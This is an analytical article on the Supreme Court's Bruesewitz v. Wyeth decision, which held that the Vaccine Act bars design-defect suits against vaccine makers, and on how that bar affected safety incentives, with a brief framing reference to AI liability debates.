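# Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011): the Vaccine Act's bar on design-defect suits and its use in debates on AI liability

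## The 1986 vaccine bargain and the Bruesewitz family's suit

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–2 that a person who suffers side effects from a covered vaccine cannot sue its maker over the vaccine's design. The bar comes from the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 (the Vaccine Act), which Congress passed in response to a shortage of one childhood vaccine. The Act limited suits against vaccine makers and gave injured people a claim on a federal compensation fund. This exchange has since become a point of comparison in arguments over who should pay for harm from artificial intelligence.

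### Tort suits and preemption

American law mostly handles injuries caused by another party's conduct or product through tort suits, in which the injured person asks a court to make that party pay. State law sets the rules, so they vary by state. A plaintiff suing over a product can usually claim negligence, which requires showing that the maker did not take reasonable care. The plaintiff can also usually claim strict liability, which requires showing only that a defect in the product caused the injury, however careful the maker was.

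Courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a contaminated batch. A warning defect is a failure to tell users or their doctors about a danger. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it is present even in units that are made correctly. To judge a design, many courts ask whether a feasible, safer alternative would have avoided the injury without compromising the product's cost and usefulness. The prospect of paying for injuries gives a manufacturer a reason to look for a safer design, an effect lawyers call deterrence.

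Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme, so Congress can bar certain suits under state law. A statute's wording often leaves unclear which suits it bars, and the Bruesewitz litigation depended on how courts read a single sentence of the Vaccine Act.

### The DTP supply crisis

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). According to the U.S. Supreme Court, vaccination had made such diseases so rare by the 1970s that the public worried less about them and more about the vaccines. Some parents blamed DTP for their children's disabilities and developmental delays and sued. Plaintiffs filed a total of nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the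 market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, shortages followed.

Families also complained that the courts paid slowly or not at all. A congressional survey suggested that vaccine suits in the early 1980s took three to four years on average, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed in support of the manufacturer. The same brief uses Japan to show the harm of losing a vaccine. After two infants died shortly after DTP shots in 1974 and 1975, the Japanese health ministry suspended the vaccine. Pertussis vaccination fell to about ten percent, and an epidemic in 1979 brought 13,000 recorded cases and 41 deaths. Investigators later concluded that the pertussis component had not caused the two infants' deaths.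 The Bruesewitzes' side drew the opposite lesson, because Japan went on to adopt a safer kind of pertussis vaccine.

### How the compensation program works

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program to address both complaints. A person seeking compensation files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer, and need not know which company made the dose. A special master, a judicial officer attached to the court, decides the petition informally. The statute allows 240 days for a decision, with two limited exceptions. The compensation is called no-fault because the petitioner does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine had a defect.

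Causation still matters, and the main tool for establishing it is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the covered vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon after the dose the first symptoms should appear. If the petitioner's injury matches an entry in kind and timing, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the Secretary must prove otherwise. A petitioner whose injury does not match can still win by proving that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

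The program compensates successful petitioners for the costs of medical care, rehabilitation and special education, for lost earning capacity and, up to a cap, for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers of petitioners who lose, provided the claim was brought in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The original Act had no source of funds. In 1987 Congress added an excise tax on every dose to fund the program, and in 1997 it set the rate at 75 cents for each disease the dose guards against. The main limits on suits apply only to vaccines given after October 1, 1988.

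Once the court enters judgment, the petitioner may accept it and give up any suit against the manufacturer, or reject it, along with any award, and bring an ordinary tort suit under state law. A petitioner may also withdraw and sue if the program misses its deadlines.

In return, manufacturers got limits on those later suits. Nobody may sue for more than $1,000 without first going through the program. A maker that complied with federal drug rules is presumed to have given proper warnings unless the plaintiff shows fraud, wrongful withholding of information or similar misconduct, or proves carelessness by clear and convincing evidence. A maker is also not liable merely because it warned the doctor and not the patient. Plaintiffs cannot recover punitive damages, which punish a defendant over and above the plaintiff's loss, from a maker that followed the rules and committed no fraud or other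 illegal act. The provision at issue in *Bruesewitz*, 42 U.S.C. § 300aa-22(b)(1), frees a manufacturer from damages if the injury was caused by "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings.

The Table also determines which vaccines the liability shield covers, so manufacturers have the shield only for products whose victims can claim compensation from the fund. A vaccine gets onto the Table only if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends it for routine use in children and Congress subjects it to the tax.

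### Hannah Bruesewitz's claim

Hannah Bruesewitz, born in October 1991, received her third dose of DTP at about 10 a.m. on April 1, 1992. Special master Millman (2002), in *Bruesewitz v. Secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services*, reconstructed the day from her medical records. At about 12:30 p.m., Hannah screamed and stiffened while her mother was feeding her. She had more episodes that afternoon, and her mother called an ambulance after one at around 8 p.m. left her limp and unresponsive. She had about 125 seizures at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, where she stayed until April 16. Nurses repeatedly noted that she was alert and playful between seizures. Doctors eventually diagnosed residual seizure disorder and developmental delay, and she still had both diagnoses at nineteen, when the Supreme Court ruled.

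Her parents, Russell and Robalee Bruesewitz, filed their petition on April 3, 1995. Just over three weeks earlier, on March 10, new regulations had removed residual seizure disorder from the Table's list of DTP injuries, so the parents could no longer rely on the program's most helpful provision for that condition. According to Peddie (2009), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the family's request that the Supreme Court hear the case, the disorder accounted for roughly 40 percent of all claims in the program. The parents still alleged a Table injury, and they also alleged encephalopathy, a general term for disease of the brain.

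The petition took more than seven years. The family's lawyers at the time caused some of the delay. They asked for postponements and, eleven days before a hearing in March 2002, tried to replace two pediatric neurologists with a neurologist who treated adults. Millman dismissed the claim in December 2002 because the injuries were not Table injuries and the family had not proved that the vaccine caused them. The program awarded $126,800 for the lawyers' fees and costs but no compensation for Hannah.

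The parents rejected the judgment in February 2003. In October 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle in 1994, in Philadelphia. They made four claims: negligent design, strict liability for a design defect, inadequate warning, and a manufacturing defect in Hannah's dose. Wyeth had the case moved to federal court, and in August 2007 the trial judge granted it summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on all four claims. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed in March 2009.

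In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth Inc* (2009), Judge Smith wrote for the appeals court that Hannah's dose came from a lot that had generated 65 reports of adverse reactions, including 39 emergency-room visits, six hospitalizations and two deaths. The family based its warning and manufacturing claims on this history, and Hannah's pediatrician later said that she would not have given the shot had she known about it. Such reports, however, record only that something happened after a dose. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* (2011) explains that the trial court found no evidence that the lot had caused any of the reactions, including Hannah's, and that the family could not overcome the presumption that warnings in line with federal rules were proper. Both courts held that the Vaccine Act preempted the design claims, so no jury considered whether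 a safer vaccine would have spared Hannah.

### The safer vaccines the family named

Hannah's vaccine, Tri-Immunol, dated from 1948 and was a "whole-cell" product, meaning its pertussis component contained whole killed bacteria. Peddie named two alternatives. The older was Tri-Solgen, which Eli Lilly made by splitting the bacterial cells with salt. It won federal approval in 1967 and a substantial share of the market, but Lilly gave up vaccines in 1975 and sold the rights to Wyeth, which by Peddie's account never sought to sell it in its original form. This argument about Hannah's dose is weaker than it seems, because Lederle made her vaccine and was still a separate company from Wyeth in 1992.

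The closer comparison is Acel-Imune, Lederle's own acellular vaccine, which contained only parts of the pertussis bacterium and was less likely to cause adverse reactions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 1991, less than four months before Hannah's shot, but only for the fourth and fifth doses of the series. The FDA approved it for the first three doses in December 1996, five months after approving a competitor's acellular vaccine for them. Hannah's doctor therefore had no acellular vaccine to give her. Peddie replied that Lederle was responsible for this because it had sought approval only for the later doses. A design-defect trial is meant to settle questions such as whether Lederle could have had an approved infant version ready by April 1992.

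A trial would also have had to settle whether the vaccine injured Hannah. Peddie calls the whole-cell vaccine neurotoxic, relying on a 1986 appeals-court opinion. Later research supports a narrower claim. In 1994 an Institute of Medicine committee judged the evidence consistent with a causal link between DTP and lasting damage in the rare child who fell seriously ill within a week of a dose, but insufficient to show that DTP raised the overall risk. In a 2001 study of some 680,000 American children in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, William Barlow and colleagues found that fever-related seizures were several times more likely on the day of a DTP shot. The children who had them were no more likely to have later seizures or developmental disabilities than other children with febrile seizures. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Neurology* that 11 of 14 patients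 with supposed vaccine encephalopathy had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene whose faults cause severe epilepsy in infancy. These studies make lasting brain injury from DTP look much less likely than it did to the parents who sued in the 1980s, but they cannot rule out a rare reaction in one child, and Hannah had no fever when her seizures began.

### The conflicting ruling in Georgia

Five months before the Third Circuit ruled, Georgia's highest court had interpreted the same sentence the opposite way. The plaintiffs, Marcelo and Carolyn Ferrari, said that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, had damaged their son's nervous system, and that the makers could have used a different preservative or sold single-dose vials that needed none. In *American Home Products Corp. v. Ferrari*, Justice Carley (2008) wrote for a unanimous court that the Vaccine Act bars a design claim only where a court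 finds, case by case, that the side effects were unavoidable. If a feasible alternative design would have prevented them, the suit can proceed. Every other court to address the point in a published opinion had held all design claims preempted. The Third Circuit agreed with those courts, reasoning that under Georgia's reading a judge or jury would have to evaluate every design claim, and the Act would bar none of them.

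So under the same federal statute, a family in Atlanta could bring a suit that a family in Philadelphia could not. Wyeth (2010), though it had won, agreed that the rulings conflicted and that the question was of national importance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* in the Georgia case, about 5,000 petitions from families who blamed vaccines for autism were then pending in the compensation program. Special masters had already rejected the first test cases because the families had not shown that vaccines caused the autism. Under the Georgia rule, though, families who lost in the program could then bring a design claim in state court, and manufacturers would face the kind of litigation that had driven companies out of the DTP market.

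The Ferraris dropped their claims while the manufacturers' appeal was pending, which risked making that case moot, and the government urged the justices to take *Bruesewitz* instead. Elena Kagan signed the government's brief as Solicitor General. She was a justice by the time the Court heard the case and took no part in it, which left eight votes. In May 2011, three months after the *Bruesewitz* decision, *American Home Products Corp. v. Ferrari* (Carley, 2011) vacated the Georgia court's earlier judgment.

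## How the justices read the word "unavoidable"

Only the two design claims remained when the case reached the Supreme Court. They depended on § 22(b)(1) of the Vaccine Act. Under that provision, manufacturers are not liable for damages "if the injury or death resulted from side effects that were unavoidable even though ..." and carried proper directions and warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court on February 22, 2011, concluded that this language bars every design claim. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Kennedy, Thomas, Breyer and Alito joined him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

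The majority and the dissent both accepted that the "unavoidable" side effects in this clause are ones that come from a vaccine's design. They disagreed about whether a court should treat that design as fixed when it asks if the maker could have avoided them. Scalia, writing for the majority, treated it as fixed, while Sotomayor, in dissent, let it vary within limits. Six weeks before the ruling, a state appeals court in Pennsylvania, where the Bruesewitzes had sued, adopted the case-by-case reading in a thimerosal suit, according to *The Preemptive Scope of the Vaccine Act*, which the law firm Cozen O'Connor wrote for clients.

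### Whether a different design counts

Scalia's central argument is that the word "unavoidable" would have no purpose in the statute if a side effect counted as avoidable whenever a different design would have prevented it. A company can always avoid a side effect by selling another vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so no side effect would ever be unavoidable. He therefore concludes that the design is "a given, not subject to question in the tort action."

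Sotomayor replied that Scalia's argument works only if useless vaccines count as alternatives. A vaccine ordinarily contains a killed or weakened germ, and removing it leaves something inert. In her view, a side effect is unavoidable when no feasible alternative design would have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. The manufacturer would have to prove this in each case. Her reply is a good answer to the argument as Scalia framed it, because "unavoidable" would still separate the side effects that meet this test from those that don't.

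Scalia's better objection, in footnote 35, was that the test is too amorphous to apply. He asked how much more an alternative may cost before it "compromises" the vaccine, and how much protection it may give up for safety. Because judges would not know, he wrote, they could not use the test to end weak cases before trial. Sotomayor pointed out that courts had been applying such a test for years. In *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* (1985), for instance, a California appeals court asked whether the maker had minimized the risk as far as science then allowed, and whether any alternative would have served the product's full purpose as effectively.

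The lawyers had already narrowed the problem at the oral argument in October 2010 (Supreme Court of the United States, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, 2010, transcript). Scalia raised the example of a safer vaccine that works in only 75 percent of cases. David Frederick, the family's lawyer, conceded that an alternative would have to be just as effective. This removes much of the vagueness about effectiveness, but not about cost. Roberts then imagined a jury comparing a vaccine that causes one death in 10,000 doses with a less effective one that causes one in 12,000. Frederick thought the manufacturer would probably win that case. Justice Kennedy worried that the manufacturer would still have to pay for its defense, and might settle.

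Scalia's and Sotomayor's readings lead to different results in a hypothetical from Justice Breyer. Vaccine X saves 10,000 lives but inevitably kills 20 children, and some years later its maker learns how to save some of them. In an extended version with invented figures, X protects 95 percent of children, and an extra purification step would remove the toxin that causes the deaths without reducing protection, but would raise the cost by 5 percent. The company doesn't add the step, and a child dies after receiving a properly made dose with approved warnings. On Scalia's reading, a court considers only the preparation and the warnings, finds both proper, and dismisses the suit. On Sotomayor's reading, the company cannot show that the death was unavoidable, so the parents may go to trial, where they must still prove that the vaccine caused the death.

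Under both readings, the parents lose if the purified version protects only 75 percent of children, and they can sue if the dose came from a contaminated batch. The hard case for Sotomayor is a purified version that protects 93 percent of children and costs 30 percent more. Frederick's concession would rule out a suit, but her own wording does not clearly do so. The hard case for Scalia is a company that knows how to save the children its vaccine would harm but does not tell the FDA. When Breyer asked, Wyeth's lawyer, Kathleen Sullivan, agreed that nothing in the law would oblige the company to tell it.

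### "Even though" and thirteen extra words

Scalia also relied on grammar, arguing that "even though" introduces a concession, a fact one would expect to prevent the result. In his reading, the side effects persist despite the best manufacturing and labeling, and a court may consider only those two precautions. He complained that Sotomayor treated the phrase as "and," turning the clause into a list of three separate conditions. She answered that his reading treats it as "because," so that good preparation and labeling make a side effect unavoidable. She wrote that nobody takes "I am happy even though it is raining" to mean that the speaker is happy because of the rain.

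Scalia's reply slightly weakens his own case. His example was "the car accident was unavoidable despite his quick reflexes." He allowed that this sentence fits two situations: either quick reflexes were the only possible way to avoid the crash, or there were other ways and they failed too. The second is close to what Sotomayor thought Congress meant, that good preparation did not prevent the injury and a better design would not have prevented it either. The grammar fits both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

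Sotomayor's strongest textual point is that Congress could have barred all design claims with a shorter sentence that freed a maker from liability if the vaccine was properly prepared and labeled. The majority's reading leaves no function for the thirteen words "the injury or death resulted from side effects that were unavoidable even though." Ginsburg had made the same point to Sullivan at the argument, and Kennedy had asked whether the explanation was "sloppy drafting." Sullivan said only that Congress could have used different words to mean the same thing.

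Scalia conceded that the majority's reading made thirteen words redundant. But he wrote that courts prefer a reading that gives every word a function only when one is available, and he argued that Sotomayor's reading also left words redundant. A maker can also avoid injuries from bad batches and poor warnings, so if "unavoidable" has its ordinary meaning, it already excludes those injuries. The fifteen words from "even though" onward would then be redundant.

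Redundancy therefore does little to help choose between the two readings. It may count slightly more against the majority, whose reading makes several words unnecessary, including "unavoidable", the term in dispute. Sotomayor's reading makes the conditions about preparation and warnings redundant, but that would be understandable if Congress copied them from another source.

### The missing third defect

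The clause mentions defects in manufacture and warnings but not the third kind of product defect, design. Scalia inferred that Congress left out design on purpose. He wrote that it would have been strange for Congress to name two kinds and leave the third to implication if it had wanted to preserve claims for all three.

This argument would be persuasive if the clause listed the suits that survive, but the clause describes a defense. Section 22(a), at the start of the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, is the closest thing to such a list. It makes state law the general rule for vaccine injuries. Sotomayor argued that design claims needed no separate mention because § 22(a) had already preserved them. But § 22(a) makes an exception for whatever subsection (b) provides, so it cannot show how far subsection (b) reaches.

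Sotomayor's argument from the word "if" is weaker. She said that the condition implies some design side effects are avoidable, and that Congress used "if" in two neighboring provisions that call for a case-by-case inquiry. Scalia answered that his reading also contains a condition, because the maker must have prepared and labeled the vaccine properly. Her contrast with the PREP Act, a later law on products for epidemics, is more telling. In that law, Congress granted immunity from "all claims for loss" and expressly mentioned design.

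### Comment k

The phrases about preparation and warnings clearly come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law written by legal scholars, not legislators. Its section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. Comment k, a note to that section, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their intended use "in the present state of human knowledge." The main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often did serious damage but was worth giving because rabies was always fatal. The seller of such a product escapes strict liability if it prepared the product properly and gave proper warning.

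Sotomayor read "unavoidable" as a reference to the doctrine in comment k. Scalia disagreed because comment k concerns "unavoidably unsafe products," while Congress wrote of "side effects that were unavoidable," and because "unavoidable" is not a rare word. This is the least convincing passage in his opinion. The Act's words about proper preparation, directions and warnings match comment k almost exactly, and Sotomayor found that "unavoidable" appears nowhere else in Title 42, the huge part of the federal code that also contains Social Security and Medicare. The U.S. Department of Justice, arguing on Wyeth's side, accepted that Congress had drawn the clause partly from comment k, and Sullivan told the justices that Congress had the comment in mind.

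The borrowing gives the family only limited help, because courts disagreed about what comment k meant. Some asked in each case whether a safer design existed. Others held that a properly made and labeled prescription drug qualified automatically, and Scalia cited decisions of this kind under the law of New York, Connecticut, Oklahoma, Alabama and Maryland. In California, another appeals court took the automatic view a year after *Kearl*, and the state's supreme court agreed with it in 1988. Carley, writing for Georgia's court, found that most states took the case-by-case approach, but he relied on surveys in decisions from 2000 and 2003, and the relevant count is the one a member of Congress could have made in 1986.

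The law was still unsettled the year before the Act. According to the National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), a manufacturer apparently would not be liable if it made its vaccine correctly and took reasonable steps to see that recipients got a warning. But the 1973 survey of the law that the Council quoted in support made an exception for injuries from "an unreasonably dangerous design." The Council's list of the few successful suits also included four over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis and polio. In that vaccine, a new preservative had activated the pertussis component, which looks much more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

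### Two reports from the same committee

Both sides found support in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's 1986 report on the bill. The committee wrote that the clause "sets forth the principle contained in Comment k," and described unavoidably unsafe products as those that cannot be made safe in the present state of human skill and knowledge. Sotomayor read this as an instruction to look for feasible alternatives. But the committee also wrote that people who cannot prove bad preparation or bad warnings "should pursue recompense in the compensation system, not the tort system." It doubted that a jury facing a badly injured child could rule for a manufacturer that had made its vaccine as safe as anyone could expect.

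Georgia's court had read the first of those passages as advice. The committee had just called the compensation program "an appealing alternative," which suggests that people had a choice. That reading is possible, but it doesn't fit the passage's wording well. Even Sotomayor conceded that the 1986 report gives the majority's view "some support."

The 1987 report is much better for the family. The Act's limits on suits could not take effect until Congress funded the compensation program. When the same committee reported on the funding law, it denied that the Act had settled whether vaccines were unavoidably unsafe. It wrote that the question "is left to the courts to determine in accordance with applicable law." The committee added that in 1986 it had rejected an amendment that would have freed makers from liability for failing to develop a safer vaccine.

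Scalia gave the 1987 committee report no weight. Legislative history can matter, he wrote, only because it may show what members understood when they voted, and nobody voting in 1986 could have read a report from 1987. He also warned that many laws need later funding, and a committee could use the occasion to rewrite them. Sotomayor answered that this was not a routine appropriation. Without the tax, § 22(b)(1) would never have taken effect, and Congress in 1987 could have declined to fund the program or adopted the Reagan administration's rival plan. It could also have granted the industry's request, made that year by Lederle's president, Robert Johnson, to amend the Act so that companies that followed federal rules would not face design claims.

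Scalia has the better rule, because a committee cannot change a law by describing it differently a year later. Still, the 1987 report and Johnson's testimony are evidence of how informed people understood the Act when it was new, and both suggest that design claims had survived. Johnson's testimony deserves somewhat less weight, because someone asking for more protection has a reason to call the existing protection inadequate.

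### Detailed rules for plumbing, none for design

The majority looked to federal vaccine regulation for confirmation. A vaccine's license sets out how the company must make it and what warnings must go with it. More than ninety FDA regulations cover manufacturing, including each plant's plumbing and ventilation. A court can use these rules to tell whether a company made a bad batch or gave a poor warning. Neither the Act nor the regulations contain anything comparable on design. Scalia asked whether an alternative design would need FDA approval, or whether it would be enough for the design to have foreign approval or to exist in a laboratory.

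Those questions applied to Hannah's case, since the FDA had approved Lederle's acellular vaccine only for older children. Justice Alito asked Frederick what would happen if an injury occurred while the FDA was still considering a safer vaccine. Frederick called that a harder case, but said a jury could ask whether a reasonable company would have sought approval sooner.

Sotomayor's answer to the argument from silence is convincing. The FDA had no design rules before 1986 either, and people could sue over vaccine design then, so the lack of rules cannot show that Congress changed anything by passing the Act. She added that the FDA does not consider whether a vaccine has the best available design. The government's lawyer had told the justices that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compares vaccines, and that for decades it preferred one polio vaccine to another. Sotomayor noted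 that these comparisons cover vaccines already on sale, not ones a company could have developed.

The Justice Department made a stronger structural argument, which Scalia did not use. Section 22(e) bars states from prohibiting suits that the Act allows. Some states, including Michigan, gave makers of FDA-approved drugs more protection than a case-by-case version of comment k would. If the Act allowed design claims, § 22(e) would override those state laws, leaving some manufacturers worse off under a statute meant to reassure them. The Department also claimed that the family's reading would have given manufacturers nothing new, since in 1986 every state offered at least the possibility of a comment k defense. Sotomayor pointed out that Wisconsin's highest court had rejected comment k in 1984 in favor of a narrower defense. In other states the defense often did not cover negligence claims,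 so a federal version would have added some protection. Her reply does not answer the Department's argument about § 22(e).

She also invoked the presumption that Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless that was its "clear and manifest" purpose. Scalia never answered this argument directly. The presumption matters a good deal if the text supports both readings almost equally, as one justice in his majority thought it did.

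### Breyer's concurrence and the majority's disclaimer

Justice Stephen Breyer joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately that the textual question "considered alone is a close one." At oral argument, he had told the government's lawyer that it was hard to say "unavoidable" means "avoidable." He based his decision on the Act's purpose and the view of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees vaccines.

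In discussing the Act's purpose, Breyer first noted that routine vaccination had cut whooping cough in the United States from more than 200,000 cases a year to about 2,300, and annual deaths from about 4,000 to about 12. Congress feared losing manufacturers. It had also created expert bodies to license vaccines and decide injury claims, and Breyer thought it odd to let juries second-guess them. The conflict would be sharpest in the suits that remained. Almost everyone who wins an award accepts it, so the people left to sue are mostly those whose claims the program has rejected, often because it found that the vaccine did not cause the injury. The committee had adopted the "principle" of comment k without deciding whether a judge, a jury or an agency should determine that a safer vaccine was possible.

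The health department told the Court that design-defect suits could bring back the crisis of the 1980s, and 22 medical and public-health organizations agreed. Breyer gave their opinion significant weight, though they were better placed to judge how lawsuits might affect vaccine supply than what Congress meant by "unavoidable." Sotomayor called the feared wave of autism suits "wholly speculative" and observed that decades of design-defect suits over prescription drugs had not caused shortages. The comparison is imperfect, since most childhood vaccines had only one or two makers.

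Sotomayor accused the majority of enacting a "bare policy preference." She was objecting to a sentence in which Scalia credited Congress with a "sensible choice" to leave judgments about vaccine design to the FDA and the National Vaccine Program, a federal research effort created by the Act, rather than to juries. Scalia replied in note 63 that the preference was Congress's, and that he had called it reasonable only to forestall the objection that no legislature could have wanted such an absurd result. Leaving design to juries might be reasonable too, he wrote, but "we express no view." *Bruesewitz* is therefore authority for what Congress chose in 1986, not for the view that experts are better than juries at judging vaccine design. Only Breyer endorsed that view, in an opinion he wrote for himself, and the majority did not need his vote.

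On the text alone, Sotomayor's reading seems at least as good as Scalia's, and her account of where the clause came from is better. The majority's stronger arguments are the courts' split over comment k, the 1986 committee's advice to use the compensation system, and the difficulty of reconciling § 22(e) with the family's reading. A court that applied the presumption against preemption strictly could reasonably have ruled for the family.

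### What the ruling bars

The ruling bars design claims over side effects whether they rest on negligence or strict liability, as Smith had held in the lower court. A plaintiff who can prove that the company carelessly ignored a safer design is barred just like one who can prove only that a safer design existed.

The Justice Department's brief set out the bar's limits. It applies only to suits for damages against manufacturers over vaccines on the Vaccine Injury Table. People can still sue over a badly made dose or an inadequate warning, subject to the Act's other restrictions, and § 22(e) prevents states from barring those suits. The government's lawyer told Justice Ginsburg that the Act also allowed the family's claim about hidden adverse reactions to Hannah's batch, which had failed for lack of evidence.

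Plaintiffs are unlikely to succeed by recasting a design claim as a warning claim. Kennedy joked at oral argument that the label need not read "Warning: We could make something better if we wanted to," and Sullivan agreed. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) concluded that the ruling had probably barred thousands of claims by families in the autism proceedings, who objected largely to what the vaccines contained.

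## What the bargain did to safety incentives and to injured people

When the U.S. Supreme Court barred design claims, it took away an injured person's only means of making a manufacturer pay for keeping an inferior design. Justice Sotomayor warned that this left a "regulatory vacuum." Federal law directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to promote safer vaccines, but it does not oblige any company to make one. The FDA considers only the designs that companies submit. It can revoke a vaccine's license if the vaccine is unsafe or ineffective, but not merely because a better design is possible. In another industry, competition might push companies to improve their designs, but Wyeth stated in its own brief that most vaccines on the childhood schedule had only one or two makers. Sotomayor argued that a company with a profitable vaccine and no serious rival will often have little reason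 to redesign it.

Scalia answered that the Act had other ways of improving vaccine designs. It created a federal program to set research priorities, and it requires manufacturers and health-care providers to report side effects. The government also monitors safety with eight managed-care organizations, and the FDA can revoke licenses. He called Sotomayor's doubts about these substitutes "probably questionable, but surely beside the point," because the Court only had to decide what Congress had enacted. But whether the substitutes work is the main question in judging the bargain as policy.

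### An invented example

Suppose a vaccine causes $2.00 of expected harm per dose, for instance because one dose in a million causes an injury that costs $2 million. A safer design would cost $1.00 more per dose to make and cut the expected harm to $0.50. These figures are all invented except the tax, which is the real rate for a vaccine against one disease.

| Cost per dose | Older design | Safer design |
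|---|---|---|
| Extra production cost | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Expected harm | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Maker's cost if it pays for the harm | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Maker's cost if it pays a flat $0.75 tax | $0.75 | $1.75 |

Switching to the safer design adds $1.00 to the cost of producing each dose but prevents $1.50 of harm, so society saves $0.50. A maker that pays for the harm gains that $0.50, while one that pays the tax instead loses $1.00 by switching, because the tax is the same for both designs. Sotomayor noted that manufacturers include the tax in the price they charge, so they may not bear the cost of the tax either.

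A tax that varied with each design's risk would restore the incentive. The tax Congress set in 1987 partly did this, at $4.56 a dose for DTP and 6 cents for a vaccine without the pertussis component. But the tax was the same $4.56 for acellular and whole-cell pertussis vaccines, so it gave DTP makers no reason to switch to the acellular kind. In 1997 the rate became 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, which ended the link to risk.

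The case for lawsuits also depends on how well courts work. If injured people recover only half of the harm, switching to the safer design costs the maker $1.00 and saves it $0.75 in damages, so it keeps the old one. In this example, switching saves the maker money only if they recover more than two thirds of the harm. Courts can also charge makers too much. If juries charged the maker another $5.00 a dose for illnesses that neither design had caused, the safer design would still be $0.50 cheaper, but the maker might stop selling both. Lederle faced a similar problem in the 1980s.

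Real manufacturers have other reasons to improve a vaccine. Parents and doctors may avoid one with a bad reputation, or pay more for a safer one. If officials stop recommending the older design, it loses most of its market, which would cost its maker far more than $1.00 a dose. The liability shield harms safety most where these pressures are weak.

### The government's evidence

The U.S. Department of Justice gave the Court two examples of safety improving without lawsuits. One was the withdrawal of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. Trials had found slightly more cases of intussusception, a form of bowel collapse, among vaccinated children. The difference was not statistically significant, so the FDA licensed the vaccine in 1998 but required further studies. By June 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the reporting system had identified ten cases. The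 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The department knew of no RotaShield tort suit that had gone forward over an injury.

RotaShield is good evidence that federal monitoring can catch a dangerous vaccine quickly. But Sotomayor was concerned about acceptable vaccines that could be better, and the mercury-based preservative thimerosal is a closer test of that. In 1999 federal health officials and the American Academy of Pediatrics said they would prefer childhood vaccines without it. Within three years manufacturers had licensed versions with little or none and had stopped making the old ones. Official advice can therefore change a design even when nobody is legally required to follow it, though a preservative is much easier to replace than the active part of a vaccine.

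The department also argued that liability could make vaccines less safe. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after millions of doses. A company that replaces an old vaccine with a better one might cause a new and rarer injury, and the injured person could cite the old vaccine as proof that the injury was avoidable. This is a real problem for the feasible-alternative test, though a court could reduce it by considering only what the company could have known at the time. That limit would not protect a company that knew of a safer design and ignored it.

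### The switch to acellular pertussis vaccine

The pertussis vaccine is the best test of whether manufacturers would replace a vaccine's main component. Japan switched from whole-cell to acellular vaccines in 1981, but in 1985 the FDA described the whole-cell vaccine as very effective and warned that any change might weaken it in ways only a large field trial could detect. The next year, trials of several acellular candidates in Sweden were associated with serious adverse events. The Justice Department called Japan's early switch a serious risk that happened to turn out well.

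The FDA approved acellular vaccines in 1991 and 1996, the CDC's advisers preferred them for all five doses from 1997, and Wyeth stopped making its whole-cell vaccine in 1998. Government figures show that no whole-cell DTP was distributed in the United States between 2006 and 2024.

The whole change happened before the 2011 ruling, so it cannot show what the ruling did. The 1986 Act's effect is also hard to isolate. Manufacturers had a strong reason to look for a safer vaccine in the mid-1980s, when families were filing hundreds of suits. They won approval after October 1988, by which time the Act's limits had taken effect and most courts that considered design claims were rejecting them. Parents' fears, Japan's example and federally sponsored trials in Europe also encouraged the change. The episode counts against any claim that shielded companies never improve a design. It does not show whether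 manufacturers would have developed a safer vaccine without the earlier lawsuits, or would have done so faster with more of them.

The safer acellular vaccine also gave weaker protection, which nobody measured until later. In a 2013 study in *Pediatrics*, Nicola Klein and colleagues compared teenagers who lived through California's 2010–11 pertussis outbreak. Those who had received four acellular doses as small children were nearly six times as likely to catch the disease as those who had received four whole-cell doses. The family's lawyer in *Bruesewitz* had conceded that an alternative design must be just as effective. The acellular vaccine might have failed that standard, but a jury hearing the case in the 2000s would not have had this evidence. The finding strongly supports Scalia's remark that the safest design is not always the best one.

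### Economic studies

In a 1994 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Richard Manning compared the price of DTP with that of the vaccine for diphtheria and tetanus alone, which attracted far fewer suits. He attributed most of the rise in DTP's price to the cost of litigation. This supports Congress's view that lawsuits were disrupting the market. But deterrence works partly by making harmful products more expensive, so a higher price isn't by itself evidence that the courts had failed. It is evidence of failure if many of the claims were unfounded, and later research on DTP and brain damage suggests that many were.

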